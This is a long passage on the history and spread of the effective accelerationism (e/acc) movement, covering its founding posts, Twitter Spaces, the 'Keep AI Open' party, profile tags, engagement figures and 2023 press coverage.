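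They presented this as a contrast with transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology. Torres disagreed in Truthdig, pointing out that most transhumanists aren't attached to biology either. Ord had written that preserving humanity forever as it is now could squander its potential, and Nick Bostrom had called the permanent loss of any chance to transform human nature a possible existential catastrophe. On this point, e/acc was much closer to some of its opponents than its founders acknowledged.

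Bostrom also worried that machines might replace people and turn out not to be conscious. The July notes dismiss that danger in a single sentence, which says there is "no need to worry" about "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones will outcompete them.

If consciousness helps a system compete, the process the authors wanted to speed up would also preserve consciousness, as swarthy wanted. If consciousness is useless or a disadvantage, the same competition would eliminate it, and e/acc would defeat the first aim of its own founding post. The authors offered no evidence for their view beyond the expectation that consciousness comes with higher intelligence. Even if they were right, humans might not survive.

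### The physics and the "will of the universe"

Jezos and bayeslord based their account of life on the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", which Truthdig calls highly speculative, and on what they called the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". In Citation Needed, Molly White complained that they had mentioned the theorem to impress technologists. Its name also combines separate results. In *On the Fluctuations of Dissipation*, the physicist Gavin Crooks (2025) lists the Jarzynski equality of 1997 and his own fluctuation theorem of 1999 as different findings, and "fluctuation-dissipation theorem" usually refers to an older one. This confusion doesn't prove England wrong, but he applied his theory to living things, and Jezos and bayeslord extended it to companies and capitalism.

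The authors treated physics as a guide to conduct. They wrote that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which they meant that the laws of thermodynamics favor futures in which larger and smarter civilizations capture more energy. Torres objected that they had inferred what ought to be the case from what is the case.

A reader made the same objection in a comment under the July notes. He imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. The doctor spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. His science could be accurate and still give the woman no reason to refuse treatment.

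Defenders of e/acc can reply that they value life and intelligence for their own sake, and use physics only to explain how these spread. This is reasonable, but the value then has to come from somewhere other than thermodynamics. In the May post, it did, and swarthy simply stated it. It also isn't obvious how much a few engineers can add if the universe already favors these futures exponentially, as the authors believed. They wrote only that e/acc should help the process along instead of slowing it, and that supporters should have "faith" in it.

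### The two texts side by side

| | May post | July notes |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make the technocapital singularity more likely, so that consciousness can flourish | Speed up the growth of civilization and intelligence toward the same singularity |
| Main authority | Nick Land, with tweets by Musk and the founders | Physics and evolutionary theory, with Land in a footnote |
| Stance on humans | They have the power to act now | They are one stage in the history of intelligence |
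| Stance on EA | A different movement, which people confuse with e/acc | Its "anti-AGI factions" are opponents |
| Call to action | Act before the turning point | Keep markets free and help intelligence move beyond biology |

The July notes identify the opposition more clearly than the May post does, but they criticize only the effective altruists who opposed AGI, a narrower target than e/acc's later reputation would suggest. A footnote explains that "EA" stands for effective altruism, apparently for readers who didn't know the movement that the name "effective accelerationism" made fun of.

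### A link to send

After 31 May, supporters could send a link to anyone who asked what e/acc was. Swarthy had included tweets by bayeslord and Jezos in the May post, with their handles, so newcomers could also see who was involved. The July notes ended with recommendations for "the original post by Swarthy" and recent posts by bayeslord, and an invitation to follow the group on Twitter, where its members often hosted Spaces. There was no organization to join or fund to support, so the next step for an interested reader was to listen to a Space.

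In March 2023 bayeslord explained why the founders had written so little. According to diyhpl.us, he said they were busy and didn't want to spend time on 50,000-word rebuttals in the style of the forum LessWrong. They preferred to publish only the principles and let people who already agreed recognize them. He thought this had given critics less to attack and helped the young movement survive, though he admitted the founders hadn't planned it.

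His explanation may be too neat because he gave it in hindsight, but it fits the May post. A numbered list doesn't require the writer to connect one point to the next, so a sympathetic reader could go from "cannot be stopped" to a call for action without noticing the missing argument, or could supply one. The explanation fits the July notes less well, because critics had plenty to attack in their physics.

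The July notes nevertheless became the better-known text. White called them the "inaugural" newsletter post defining e/acc, overlooking swarthy's May post. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés dates the movement's canonical newsletter texts from July 2022 but also quotes swarthy's definition from May. She also quotes a "manifesto" that describes the universe as "an optimization process" and warns that "going back is not an option". She gives no date for it, but it combines the physics in the July notes with the inevitability in the May post, which suggests that it was written later than both.

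By December 2023 the founders had also published more practical aims. Truthdig quotes some of them, including transport between planets and stars, and government policies to increase population and economic growth. Many people could support these aims without having an opinion on entropy or machine consciousness.

That month the writer Giulio Prisco, who had belonged since the 1990s to an older group of technological optimists called the extropians, read the founding texts as a newcomer to e/acc. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), he wrote that the e/acc newsletter now collected the movement's foundational writings and that the July notes interested him most. He placed the footnote on Land in the notes' "original version", so a second version was probably circulating by then.

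Prisco agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe and that they would eventually have to leave biology behind. He was less sure about the physics, and thought that explaining life and consciousness might require new physics. But he had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none.

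## Twitter Spaces, podcasts and gatherings

Jezos and bayeslord ended the July notes by inviting readers to their Twitter Spaces, which began before the notes, the newsletter and the movement's name. In a Space in March 2023, Jezos told listeners, "This is where e/acc was born," according to an attendee's typed notes, diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023).

bayeslord remembered very small audiences. In the early Spaces he and Jezos talked in front of five or ten people, perhaps twenty. One night at about 2 AM, with five people listening, somebody took notes on the conversation, and the group put them on Substack. He didn't say which text he meant, but it was probably the May post, whose numbered points read like notes. He placed these talks "a year ago", in the spring of 2022, about two years later than in Asparouhova's account.

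### From listener to speaker

bayeslord often acted as host, at least in 2023. He posted the link to one well-known Space in March and opened another with a joke about selling timeshares in the singularity. Listeners who wanted to talk sent a request, and the host could then bring them "up" to speak. With ten people in the audience, a newcomer could overhear an argument and join it within minutes.

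Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, got involved after people kept replying "that's e/acc" to his tweets. The replies led him to read the founders' posts, which he found explained the world in ways he already understood. By March 2023 he was asking many of the questions in their Spaces.

Late-night audio conversations suited people who Jezos said wanted to speak without a PR department censoring them. At 3 AM they were off work, and few colleagues were likely to join. But speaking exposed their voices, and *Forbes* later used recordings of Jezos to help identify him.

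Audio also let the group argue at greater length. Jezos admitted that many of its tweets were "shitposty", which he attributed to Twitter's algorithm, and said no tweet could do justice to a subtle debate. In a Space, someone who came for the jokes could hear the reasoning and find out whether they liked the people making them.

Roose reports that the group also bonded in group chats between Spaces. Little from those chats is public, but the March notes contain a few hints of private conversations. bayeslord had recently sent part of a podcast to Grimes, a Canadian musician and former partner of Elon Musk. She thought it was excellent and told him she would never have guessed his views from the way he tweeted. In another Space, a guest asked what might turn the dispute over AI violent. bayeslord replied that the group had talked about this a lot in private, and later disavowed any violence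 in e/acc's name.

He also estimated that the group had spent "1000s of hours" in Spaces. Even if they started in January 2022, two thousand hours by March 2023 would mean more than four and a half hours a day. He was probably exaggerating, or adding up several people's time.

### Marc Andreessen asks if he qualifies

Almost no public record remains of those early conversations. The fullest early records all come from ten days in March 2023, when the founders held a Space with the investor Marc Andreessen, appeared on a podcast, and held a Space with Grimes. By then e/acc was nine months old and attracting famous guests, so these sessions are a poor guide to the 2 AM conversations that five people heard the previous spring.

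Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined on 3 March. The speakers agreed about nearly everything, although diyhpl.us titled the notes as a contest between him and bayeslord. Andreessen said he wasn't sure he was "a full effective accelerationist". He called himself an "un-ironic" one, saying that he wanted more growth, while most accelerationists on the left and right wanted to speed things up until something broke. He thought society's main problem since the 1970s had been too little change, and that without growth, politics turned into a fight over who got what. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos told him he had "nailed it".

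Andreessen's summary did not mention thermodynamics or machine consciousness. Jezos was evidently happy to accept a supporter based on a view about economic growth that people in technology had held for years. This made e/acc much easier to join than the July notes suggest.

Later in the session, Andreessen compared people who wrote about AI safety to Lenin. He described Lenin as a crank whose articles nobody read until the German government sent him back to Russia with money. He warned the group about "scribblers" and governments that back them, and the founders of e/acc did not object.

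In the March notes, Andreessen is still asking whether he qualifies as e/acc. Roose later wrote that Andreessen had joined the group's Spaces and proclaimed his belief in effective accelerationism. He may well have done so in other sessions, and by December his profile included "e/acc".

### The Moment of Zen episode

The best recorded example from this period is *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, an episode of the podcast *Moment of Zen* that was released on 11 March 2023 and is still available. In it, bayeslord and Jezos talked for more than two hours with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Nathan Labenz, the host of another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*.

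After a short introduction to e/acc, the group spent 15 minutes on how it differed from effective altruism and 19 on the idea that it was "bottoms-up". They then discussed transhumanism, keeping calm during the singularity, and why "AI safety" was the wrong way to frame the problem. From the 56-minute mark, they spent 28 minutes on objections and the case for AI safety. They went on to discuss upgrading civilization's infrastructure, whether e/acc was "anti-fragile" (strengthened by shocks), and whether society would mishandle AI as it had nuclear power. Toward the end, they asked whether people today were in the position of Neanderthals before modern humans arrived, and finished with the benefits that would be lost to "doomerism".

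The founders used "bottoms-up" to describe both an economy and a movement without central direction. In the Space with Andreessen eight days earlier, Jezos had extended the July notes' case against central control to e/acc itself. He wanted a culture whose members would speed up technology without anyone giving them orders. But he also called it "an inverse design of a culture", meaning that he had started with the behavior he wanted and worked back to beliefs that would produce it.

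Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and was looking for allies, told Dodds that e/acc didn't seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. Dodds's article, *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, also quotes the movement's own wiki, which called Jezos "the primary leader of the leaderless movement".

The episode is also one of the few early conversations with a known audience figure. A saved copy of the Moment of Zen video's YouTube page shows 12,402 views and 246 likes. The view count excludes people who listened in podcast apps and may include people who found the video after *Forbes* made Jezos famous. Still, the audience was far larger than the early Spaces had.

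### Grimes and the heroes

Grimes joined the founders on 12 March for her first Twitter Space. She described herself as "anti-doomer" and thought they agreed on most things, but she told them, "You are freaking people out," and wanted them to change how they talked.

She argued on tactical grounds that the founders' remarks about the futility of trying to stop "the train", which bayeslord had been tweeting about since 30 May 2022, were frightening people at nonprofits into lobbying for the government regulation the founders opposed. She said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for regulation, and that she'd had to because of the founders' posts. She also thought that attacking doomers led curious people to read about doom, on which there was far more material than on optimism. She advised the founders to tweet as though the whole world were reading and to open new anonymous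 accounts for their jokes.

The New Atlantis prints "You are freaking people out" and the warning about nonprofits as one continuous remark. In the notes, between the two, Jezos asks whether AI accelerationism has come up among regulators at all, and bayeslord says he hasn't seen anything like it. The shortened quotation is fair to Grimes, but it leaves out evidence of how little the founders knew about who was listening.

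Jezos didn't want to tone down e/acc's message. He said friends of his who worked on powerful technologies got depressed because "the whole system" told them they were bad, so he thought, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." He then asked whether e/acc was supposed to soften its message now that it had traction. If e/acc's purpose was to raise engineers' morale, softening it to reassure everyone else would defeat that purpose.

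When Roose quoted the remark that December, he told readers that it came from an attendee's transcript, so the *Times* column doesn't independently confirm what Jezos said. He tidied the grammar and ended the quotation before Jezos's complaint that the system also told engineers they made too much money. The notes are good evidence of what people argued but weaker evidence of their exact words, because they contain obvious mishearings. In one place Jezos discusses a "shibboleth" meme about a Lovecraftian monster. He must have said "shoggoth", the tentacled creature that AI researchers draw behind a smiley-face mask to represent a language model.

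Grimes replied to the point about heroes that unease was natural for anyone with power over other people's lives. "When you feel pain, it's because you're causing pain," she told the group, and she thought engineers should learn from the feeling instead of blaming it on opponents of progress. Nobody really answered her, and Masad spoke next about big companies using safety as an excuse to shut out competitors.

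Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, later gave Dodds a less favorable version of Jezos's account. He called e/acc a "balm" for highly paid researchers who were automating away other people's jobs, because it let them see themselves as heroes in a cosmic story. He and Jezos agree that the ideology makes engineers feel better about their work, but they disagree about whether the engineers have any reason to feel bad.

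### Opponents in the audience

Some effective altruists also listened to the Spaces, and one wrote on effective altruism's online forum that Jezos and other speakers had seriously argued that the universe's purpose was to increase entropy as fast as possible, and that humanity should therefore share that purpose. (Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.) When people objected, as Torres also did, that what the universe does need not be good, the speakers replied that fighting it was pointless because you would lose. The listener called this entropy worship and found it cowardly, but worried about sounding uncharitable.

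If they said that, they had changed the subject, because being unbeatable doesn't make an opponent right. The account is believable, since the July notes also recommended following the "will of the universe". But it comes from an opponent who didn't date the Spaces or quote the speakers directly.

In September 2023, another opponent debated Jezos, bayeslord and other supporters in a Space on X (formerly Twitter), arguing that AI was extremely likely to bring disaster soon. He kept a recording and released it more than two years later as Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), which runs nearly four hours. The title and introduction are his, but listeners can hear the founders answer a hostile guest directly and at length.

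### Parties and hackathons

By March 2023 supporters were also meeting offline, sometimes with their opponents. In the Space with Andreessen, Jezos mentioned parties where e/accs and effective altruists "hang out and it's all good". Grimes had noticed that people at parties who only wanted to understand how AI models worked inside would first apologize at length and insist that they weren't doomers. Jezos, by contrast, thought engineers were made to feel ashamed of building AI. Both could be right if the pressure at work was against building AI and the pressure at parties was against expressing doubts about it.

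Roose mentions Bay Area "and beyond" parties and hackathons (events where small teams race to build something), but gives no numbers for them. Dodds, writing the month after *Forbes* identified Verdon, reported that an AI engineer, Rohan Pandey, had recently organized a gathering of about 65 people, including well-known start-up founders and investors. According to Effective Accelerationism's event listing *E/acc Hackathon*, 214 people went to a hackathon in London, where judges considered whether each project was a "moonshot" and whether the team had got it working for real users. That event may have taken place after 2023, so it can't help measure the movement's early growth.

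### "Keep AI Open"

The best-documented gathering was the "Keep AI Open" party on 6 November 2023 at 1015 Folsom, a nightclub in San Francisco. It started a few hours after OpenAI's first developer conference, held nearby the same day. Roose called the party "a coming-out bash of sorts" for e/acc.

He described a mostly young, mostly male crowd of hundreds. A big banner read "Accelerate or Die", and another sign showed a diagram of a neural network captioned "Come and Take It". Texan settlers put that slogan on a flag in 1835, when Mexican troops came to collect a cannon from them, and American gun owners have used it since. At the party, it implied that the government might try to confiscate AI. Screens showed anime images and the messages "Keep AI open" and "Liberate AI", and a start-up handed out fliers announcing that "the messenger to the gods" was available.

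Grimes was the DJ. Roose wrote that the crowd danced to her set, but The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party but says she disagrees* (2023), relying on *The San Francisco Standard*, reported that seven of the more than 300 guests danced. The two reporters may have looked at the dance floor at different times. The guests were not necessarily all supporters, because the city was full of developers looking for an afterparty that night.

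Some of the music press also confused the party with the conference. Stereogum called it "the OpenAI event", and Exclaim!'s *Grimes scolds OpenAI partygoers, proceeds to DJ for them* described it as part of OpenAI's program. The Fader reported that OpenAI had not sponsored the party. The movement had no organization, but Verdon's company, Extropic, was one of the sponsors, according to Dodds.

From the DJ booth, Grimes told the guests that she disagreed with "the sentiment of this party" and that people needed to find safer ways to handle AI. On X, she explained that she was playing "in enemy territory" because she believed in healthy discussion. She called e/acc "just a meaningless aesthetic that gestures towards a shared vision" and said that regulation was good, although eight months earlier she had begged a lobbyist not to ask for it.

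## The "e/acc" tag in profiles and other measures of spread

The "Keep AI Open" party in San Francisco drew a few hundred guests, but people anywhere could show their support by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. The tag became the most visible sign of the movement, and several reporters took its appearance on famous people's profiles as evidence that e/acc was spreading.

### How a profile tag spreads

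The tag was easy to add, and in a display name it appeared on every post. Replies mattered most because they reached strangers. A supporter with 200 followers who replied to a celebrity put "e/acc" in front of the celebrity's readers, even if the conversation was about something unrelated.

The tag also means nothing to someone who hasn't seen it before. Anyone can understand a label like "pro-technology", but a reader who keeps seeing "e/acc" after people's names has to look it up or ask. Many users asked, which gave supporters a chance to reply with a definition or a link to the founders' newsletter. Those replies displayed the tag again.

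Supporters could also use the tag to find one another. E/acc had no membership list, but a user who noticed the tag in an argument between strangers could follow the person who had it and join the next Space. A commenter in a much later discussion under worldspiritsockpuppet's post thought this was too little to hold a movement together. The commenter wrote that supporters had nothing to do that set them apart from other technology enthusiasts, except perhaps "posting a bit on twitter".

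Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, has compared labels like this one to naming your college in your bio, because people want to be associated with something larger that reflects well on them. Santiago Cortés, who quotes him, noticed that many accounts with the tag belonged to ordinary users and suspected that they hoped to group themselves with famous investors. If so, a tag that in June 2022 marked someone who knew a few odd accounts could also mark an admirer of Marc Andreessen by late 2023.

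The tag takes so little effort to add that it is a poor measure of conviction. Some people will add it as a joke or because their friends have, while others agree with e/acc and never add it. In the same later discussion, a supporter inspired by Jezos wrote that he knew many e/acc people on X who didn't always use the label.

### The first tags and the famous ones

The oldest surviving tags belong to the founders. Jezos and bayeslord both have "e/acc" in their display names in Know Your Meme's copy of the May post. The copy may date from 2 June 2022.

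The earliest dated report of the tag on a famous profile came fifteen months later. According to *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (The Irish Times, 7 September 2023), Andreessen and Garry Tan had both added it to their profiles on X. Tan runs Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups. Andreessen had told the founders on 3 March that he wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist, so he probably added the tag between those dates.

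The newspaper introduced e/acc to general readers in Dublin as an obscure philosophy that had "begun popping up" in profiles. On the same day, a user on X was already joking about how many variants of the label existed, posting "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks". Santiago Cortés counted at least seven variants that December.

For three other well-known supporters, the earliest dated source is Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis, which was out by 13 February 2024.

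| Person | Known as | Earliest dated source | What the source reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | The Irish Times, 7 September 2023 | Tag on his X profile |
| Garry Tan | President of Y Combinator | The Irish Times, 7 September 2023 | Tag on his X profile |
| Chris Prucha | Co-founder of Notion, which makes note-taking software | The New Atlantis, by 13 February 2024 | Interest in e/acc, perhaps a tag |
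| Ciaran Lee | Co-founder of Intercom, which makes customer-service software | The New Atlantis, by 13 February 2024 | Interest in e/acc, perhaps a tag |
| Jim O'Neill | Science investor and former government official | The New Atlantis, by 13 February 2024 | Interest in e/acc, perhaps a tag |

These are the latest dates by which each person had shown support, and any of them could have done so months earlier. The last three entries are also less definite than they look, because Asparouhova wrote that e/acc had caught the attention of all five people and that "some of" them used the tag, without saying which. Archived copies of their profile pages could show who used it, if anyone saved them at the right time.

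Besides using the tag, Tan co-hosted an e/acc panel in September 2023 where Jezos, still pseudonymous, appeared on screen as a muscular, bare-chested avatar, according to *Mother Jones*. The magazine also reported that Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive notorious for raising prices, had the tag in his display name. Its article came out after *Forbes* identified Jezos in early December, so it can't show that Shkreli was an early adopter.

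Evidence about less famous users is mostly impressions. Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer and an editor at the AI magazine *The Gradient*, told Santiago Cortés that he had noticed the label on more and more profiles a few months before December 2023. Smith (2023) joked in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, published on 14 December, that "e/acc" was now the badge of honour for founders who used to display pictures of bored apes, a series of digital collectibles that were fashionable and expensive during the cryptocurrency boom. Both men described a trend they had seen in their own feeds, and neither gave a number.

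Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is often mentioned with the adopters but isn't one of them. He once replied to a tweet by Jezos, "you cannot out-accelerate me". Roose, who reported the reply without a date, called it a joke, and it doesn't commit Altman to any of e/acc's beliefs. In the spring of 2023, Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent problems with AI, a position that the founders of e/acc disliked. His reply does show that he had noticed Jezos and was willing to joke with him in public.

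### Likes and views

Know Your Meme's entry preserves like counts for six posts about e/acc by people outside the founding group.

| Date | Post | Likes | Views | Likes per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2022 | Joke design for an e/acc flag | 211 | – | – |
| 16 October 2022 | Joke about a shortage of Adderall | 176 | – | – |
| 17 October 2022 | Complaint about an e/acc supporter at a meetup | 214 | – | – |
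| 30 January 2023 | Video meme in favor of abundant energy | 1,109 | 417,400 | 2.7 |
| 8 March 2023 | Grimes's proposal for "A/acc" | 4,206 | 763,300 | 5.5 |
| 10 March 2023 | Parody about a young software engineer | 1,190 | 178,500 | 6.7 |

Twitter started showing view counts in December 2022, so the three older posts have none.

Grimes's post got about 20 times as many likes as the flag, posted 262 days earlier. That averages out to a doubling roughly every two months, but the entire increase came after the two October posts, which got about as many likes as the flag had in June.

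The estimate also depends heavily on which post comes last. With the parody of 10 March as the end point instead of Grimes's post, likes rose less than sixfold and doubled about every three and a half months. The growth rate is nearly halved because Grimes was much more famous than the parody's author, not because of anything that happened to e/acc in the two days between the posts.

The choice of starting point matters even more. Jezos's tweet of 31 May 2022 had three likes when swarthy copied it into his newsletter, so a writer who started from that count could claim that interest had grown 1,400-fold. But swarthy probably copied the tweet within a day or two of its posting, whereas Know Your Meme checked the flag's likes after ten months.

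Grimes's post is also an odd measure of support for e/acc, since she was proposing to change it. She suggested "A/acc", for "aligned acceleration", and asked how she could persuade people to pursue every kind of acceleration while increasing alignment research a thousandfold. She asked for "mentats", the human computers of the novel *Dune*, to help. Four days later, she told the founders in a Twitter Space that they were frightening people.

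People seem to have wanted to discuss Grimes's post. Users quoted it (reposted it with their own comment) 182 times and reposted it without comment 207 times, compared with 9 quotes and 88 plain reposts for the 10 March parody. She had asked for ideas, so some of the comments were presumably answers, and others may have been objections. The likes don't show whether readers supported e/acc, supported her amendment to it, or were just fans of hers.

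The same problem affects the jokes. The parody of 10 March adapts a speech from the film *Good Will Hunting*, in which Matt Damon's character humiliates a student by predicting which books the student will agree with next. In the Twitter version, a first-year software engineer has been reading Eliezer Yudkowsky and is sure that AI is dangerous, until next week, when he'll read some e/acc tweets and start predicting utopia. The author was mocking people who believe whatever they read last. The October complaint called e/acc's ideology "severely cucked", a crude insult meaning weak and submissive. Both authors expected readers to recognize the name, which is evidence that e/acc was well known more than that people agreed with it.

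An editor at a website about memes chose all six posts, probably in April 2023, judging by the age of the counts. Such an editor looks for posts that did well and leaves out the hundreds that nobody liked. Interest in AI as a whole had also jumped after the release of ChatGPT. Separating e/acc's growth from that increase would require comparing these posts with posts about AI from the same weeks that didn't mention e/acc.

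Twitter's software also gave extra visibility to a short list of accounts, according to a report covered in *Twitter is secretly boosting 35 users including LeBron James and Marc Andreessen* (Prakash, 2023). If it still did so when Andreessen added the e/acc tag, his profile showed the tag to many more people than an ordinary account with the same number of followers could have reached.

### Missing follower counts

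Nobody appears to have published a running count of accounts with the tag, or a dated follower count for any of the four founders from before December 2023. The earliest follower count is for Jezos, who had 67,100 followers just after *Forbes* named him. Some of them may have followed him because of the article.

Earlier follower counts would help, but they would need careful handling because Jezos used the handle @BasedBeff in June 2022 and @BasedBeffJezos later. He kept his followers if he renamed his account, but if he opened a second one, he started from zero, and a graph of the new account's followers would exaggerate how fast his audience grew.

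Many followers also never do anything visible to others. PinkNews' *Elon Musk has millions of Twitter followers* (August 2023) reported data that the software developer Travis Brown had collected on Musk's 153 million followers. About 42% of them had no followers themselves, and more than 62 million had never tweeted. Plenty of real people open an account only to read, so these figures don't show that most of the accounts were fake, as the article's headline claimed. Musk is an extreme case, and the founders of e/acc, with far smaller audiences, may have had a higher share of active followers.

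### What a proper count would need

Researchers have counted other profile tags properly. *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence* (Tucker and Jones, 2023) measured how many American Twitter users put lists such as "she/her" or "he/him" in their bios between 2015 and 30 June 2022. Most of its method would work for "e/acc".

They began by deciding whom to count, which was accounts that had tweeted and gave a location in the United States. From a random 1% of all public tweets, they recorded each author's bio as it stood when the tweet went out. This solves the problem that profiles don't show their earlier versions. If an account turned up more than once in a year, they kept one record at random, so someone who tweeted 100 times counted the same as someone who tweeted once. They then calculated how common each term was:

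prevalence = (bios containing the term ÷ all bios) × 10,000

In the first half of 2022, "she/her" appeared in about 224 of every 10,000 bios and "he/him" in about 158.

Dividing the number of bios with the tag by the number of all bios would be especially important for e/acc, because the accounts on Twitter were changing. After Musk bought the company in October 2022, people opened new accounts at a record pace while many automated accounts closed, according to VOX-Pol's *The Last Twitter Census*. These changes alone could have raised or lowered the number of accounts with any given tag.

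Tucker and Jones's software treated most punctuation marks as breaks between terms, but not slashes or hyphens. It would therefore have recognized "e/acc" as a single term, but a search for that term would have missed "Jezos-e/acc" typed without spaces. Anyone adapting the method would have to search display names as well as bios, and decide whether variants such as "A/acc" count as support.

The hardest problem would be the tag's rarity. Tucker and Jones's sample caught about 200,000 American accounts a day, out of roughly 77 million. If 1,000 of those accounts had the tag, or 0.13 per 10,000, a typical day's sample would include two or three of them. The count could easily go from one on Monday to five on Tuesday with no change in the real number, so a researcher would have to combine weeks or months of data. The sample would also overrepresent supporters who tweeted all day and miss people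 who only read Twitter.

The published data end one month after the founders added their tags. Tucker and Jones left out the following months because Twitter's data feed became unreliable in August 2022, they switched to a new version of it in September, and the company changed owners in October. They kept collecting data, so the records needed to count e/acc tags may exist on a university server.

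Even a good count would not show why people added the tag. Tucker and Jones found that users with pronoun lists tended to follow one another, and offered three possible reasons. People may choose to follow others who display pronouns. They may follow people who are similar in other ways, such as politics, and who also happen to display them. Or they may copy the habit from accounts they already follow. All three would produce the same clusters, and more than one could apply.

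It can be hard to tell whether someone copied the tag from others or used it to name an opinion they already held. Andreessen, for example, talked with the founders in March 2023 and had the tag by September, which looks like copying, but he already wanted faster economic growth. To test for copying across thousands of users, a researcher would need to know when each one added the tag and whom they were following at the time.

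### A poll on left and right

The only figure on supporters' politics comes from a Twitter poll that asked effective accelerationists how they identified themselves. Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that the answers split roughly evenly between left and right. She calls the poll informal but thinks it may be meaningful because the movement was so close-knit and mostly online.

Her argument would be stronger if most supporters had seen the poll and voted. She doesn't report how many people voted, when the poll ran or whose account posted it. Twitter polls reach mainly the poster's followers, and anyone who sees one can vote, including opponents and the merely curious. People who vote may also differ from those who scroll past. For example, if 70% of supporters leaned right but those on the left were a little more than twice as likely to answer, the poll would come out even, however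 many people voted.

An even split also leaves out people who would choose neither side. Commenters under worldspiritsockpuppet's post described e/acc both as a product of right-wing frustration with moralizing politics and as mostly apolitical, going by the supporters they had come across. Jezos told Asparouhova's readers that the culture war between left and right was the "previous" one, and that the new choice was between acceleration and death.

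## From online notice to press coverage in 2023

Press coverage of e/acc is easier to date than the spread of the "e/acc" tag, because nearly every article has a date and nobody recorded when most supporters added the tag. The earliest press article that later writers cite appeared in *Business Insider* on 28 July 2023, fourteen months after the first tweets. Less than five months later, *The New York Times* had covered e/acc and a member of President Biden's cabinet had warned against it.

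### Critics and collectors of memes

Critics and people who catalogue internet jokes noticed e/acc before reporters did. Timnit Gebru shared a link to the July notes in February 2023. Around April, an editor at Know Your Meme called e/acc an "ideology and movement" whose ideas had achieved "moderate virality". According to the entry, supporters drew on Nick Land's theories and believed that AI and large language models would bring a "post-scarcity technological utopia". This description omits the thermodynamics and new forms of life in the founders' posts. It also mentions language models, which fits the months after ChatGPT better than May 2022, when swarthy wrote about AI and markets in general.

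People curious about e/acc copied the entry's definition. One user of the forum LessWrong, who had been "hearing murmurs" about e/acc, quoted it in a question to other members. The user had looked at the July notes, felt unqualified to judge their physics, and suspected that e/acc was mostly memes on Twitter, but still asked whether it might seriously speed up AI research. The user probably posted the question before Twitter changed its name in July 2023, because the quotation has "Twitter" where a later copy of the entry has "X".

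### Obscure theory, cult, religion

*Business Insider* called e/acc Silicon Valley's "favorite obscure theory about progress at all costs" in a headline that also said Marc Andreessen had embraced it. He had therefore made his support public by late July, six weeks before *The Irish Times* reported the tag on his profile.

The Irish columnist called e/acc the "latest obscure philosophy". The columnist had found many explanations of it, some about thermodynamics and others about generative AI, and reduced them to an idea hardly anyone would dispute, that rapid technological development would bring real changes to society. The columnist quoted no supporters and spent much of the column warning that the technology industry has a poor record of foreseeing the harm it does.

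The tone changed a month later. On 7 October *The Information*, a subscription news site about the technology industry, published an article by Margaux MacColl headlined "It's a Cult", which the rest of the headline followed by describing e/acc as a pro-AI movement "taking over Silicon Valley". In ten weeks, headlines had gone from presenting e/acc as an obscure theory to presenting it as a dominant movement, but nobody had counted its supporters, so it was unclear whether e/acc itself had changed as much.

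The headline put "It's a Cult" in quotation marks, marking it as someone's opinion. A Gizmodo writer discussing Andreessen's latest manifesto then wrote that people had "appropriately" called the group a cult. Global Player's podcast episode *e/acc* thanks MacColl and cites her long article as its basis. But the episode's written description of e/acc follows the entry a Know Your Meme editor had written that spring almost sentence by sentence, including the remarks about Twitter Spaces and Substack.

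Both sides accused each other of being religious. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay in *The Economist*, Henry Farrell recalled that in June Andreessen had called people who feared AI a "cult". Farrell thought the backlash against them was becoming a "religion of the engineers". On 10 November the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran an article on the subject by Simon Hurtz, under a headline meaning "Their god is AI". These comparisons fit the movement's excitement and talk of cosmic destiny, but they suggest more discipline than it could have had, since anyone could leave by editing their profile.

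### Two camps

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November. Two days later Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune*, explained the news as a conflict between accelerationists and doomers. He built his article, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023), from posts on X. Andreessen had posted "E/acc!" on Saturday. Jezos had written that effective altruists and doomers had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt", and advised his readers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly". Lichtenberg took his definition of e/acc from *Business Insider*.

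Molly White objected to describing the debate over AI as a contest between effective accelerationism and effective altruism in an essay in Citation Needed, which a user of the forum MetaFilter linked to on 27 November. She pointed out that most people who care about responsible AI development aren't effective altruists, so this description left out most of the debate. She also thought the phrase "effective accelerationism" was only beginning to enter the mainstream.

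Roose had more first-hand material for his *New York Times* column of 10 December. He described the "Keep AI Open" party in detail, and he had known about e/acc for about a year. He had at first dismissed it as a "fringe novelty", the work of Twitter-addicted tech workers who felt persecuted. But in the version that DT Next reprinted, the only person he quotes from his own interviews is a critic, Peter Park. Verdon declined to speak to him, so Roose took the founders' side of the story from their 2022 manifesto and an attendee's transcript of a Space. He relied on *Forbes* for Verdon's identity, which the magazine had published nine days earlier.

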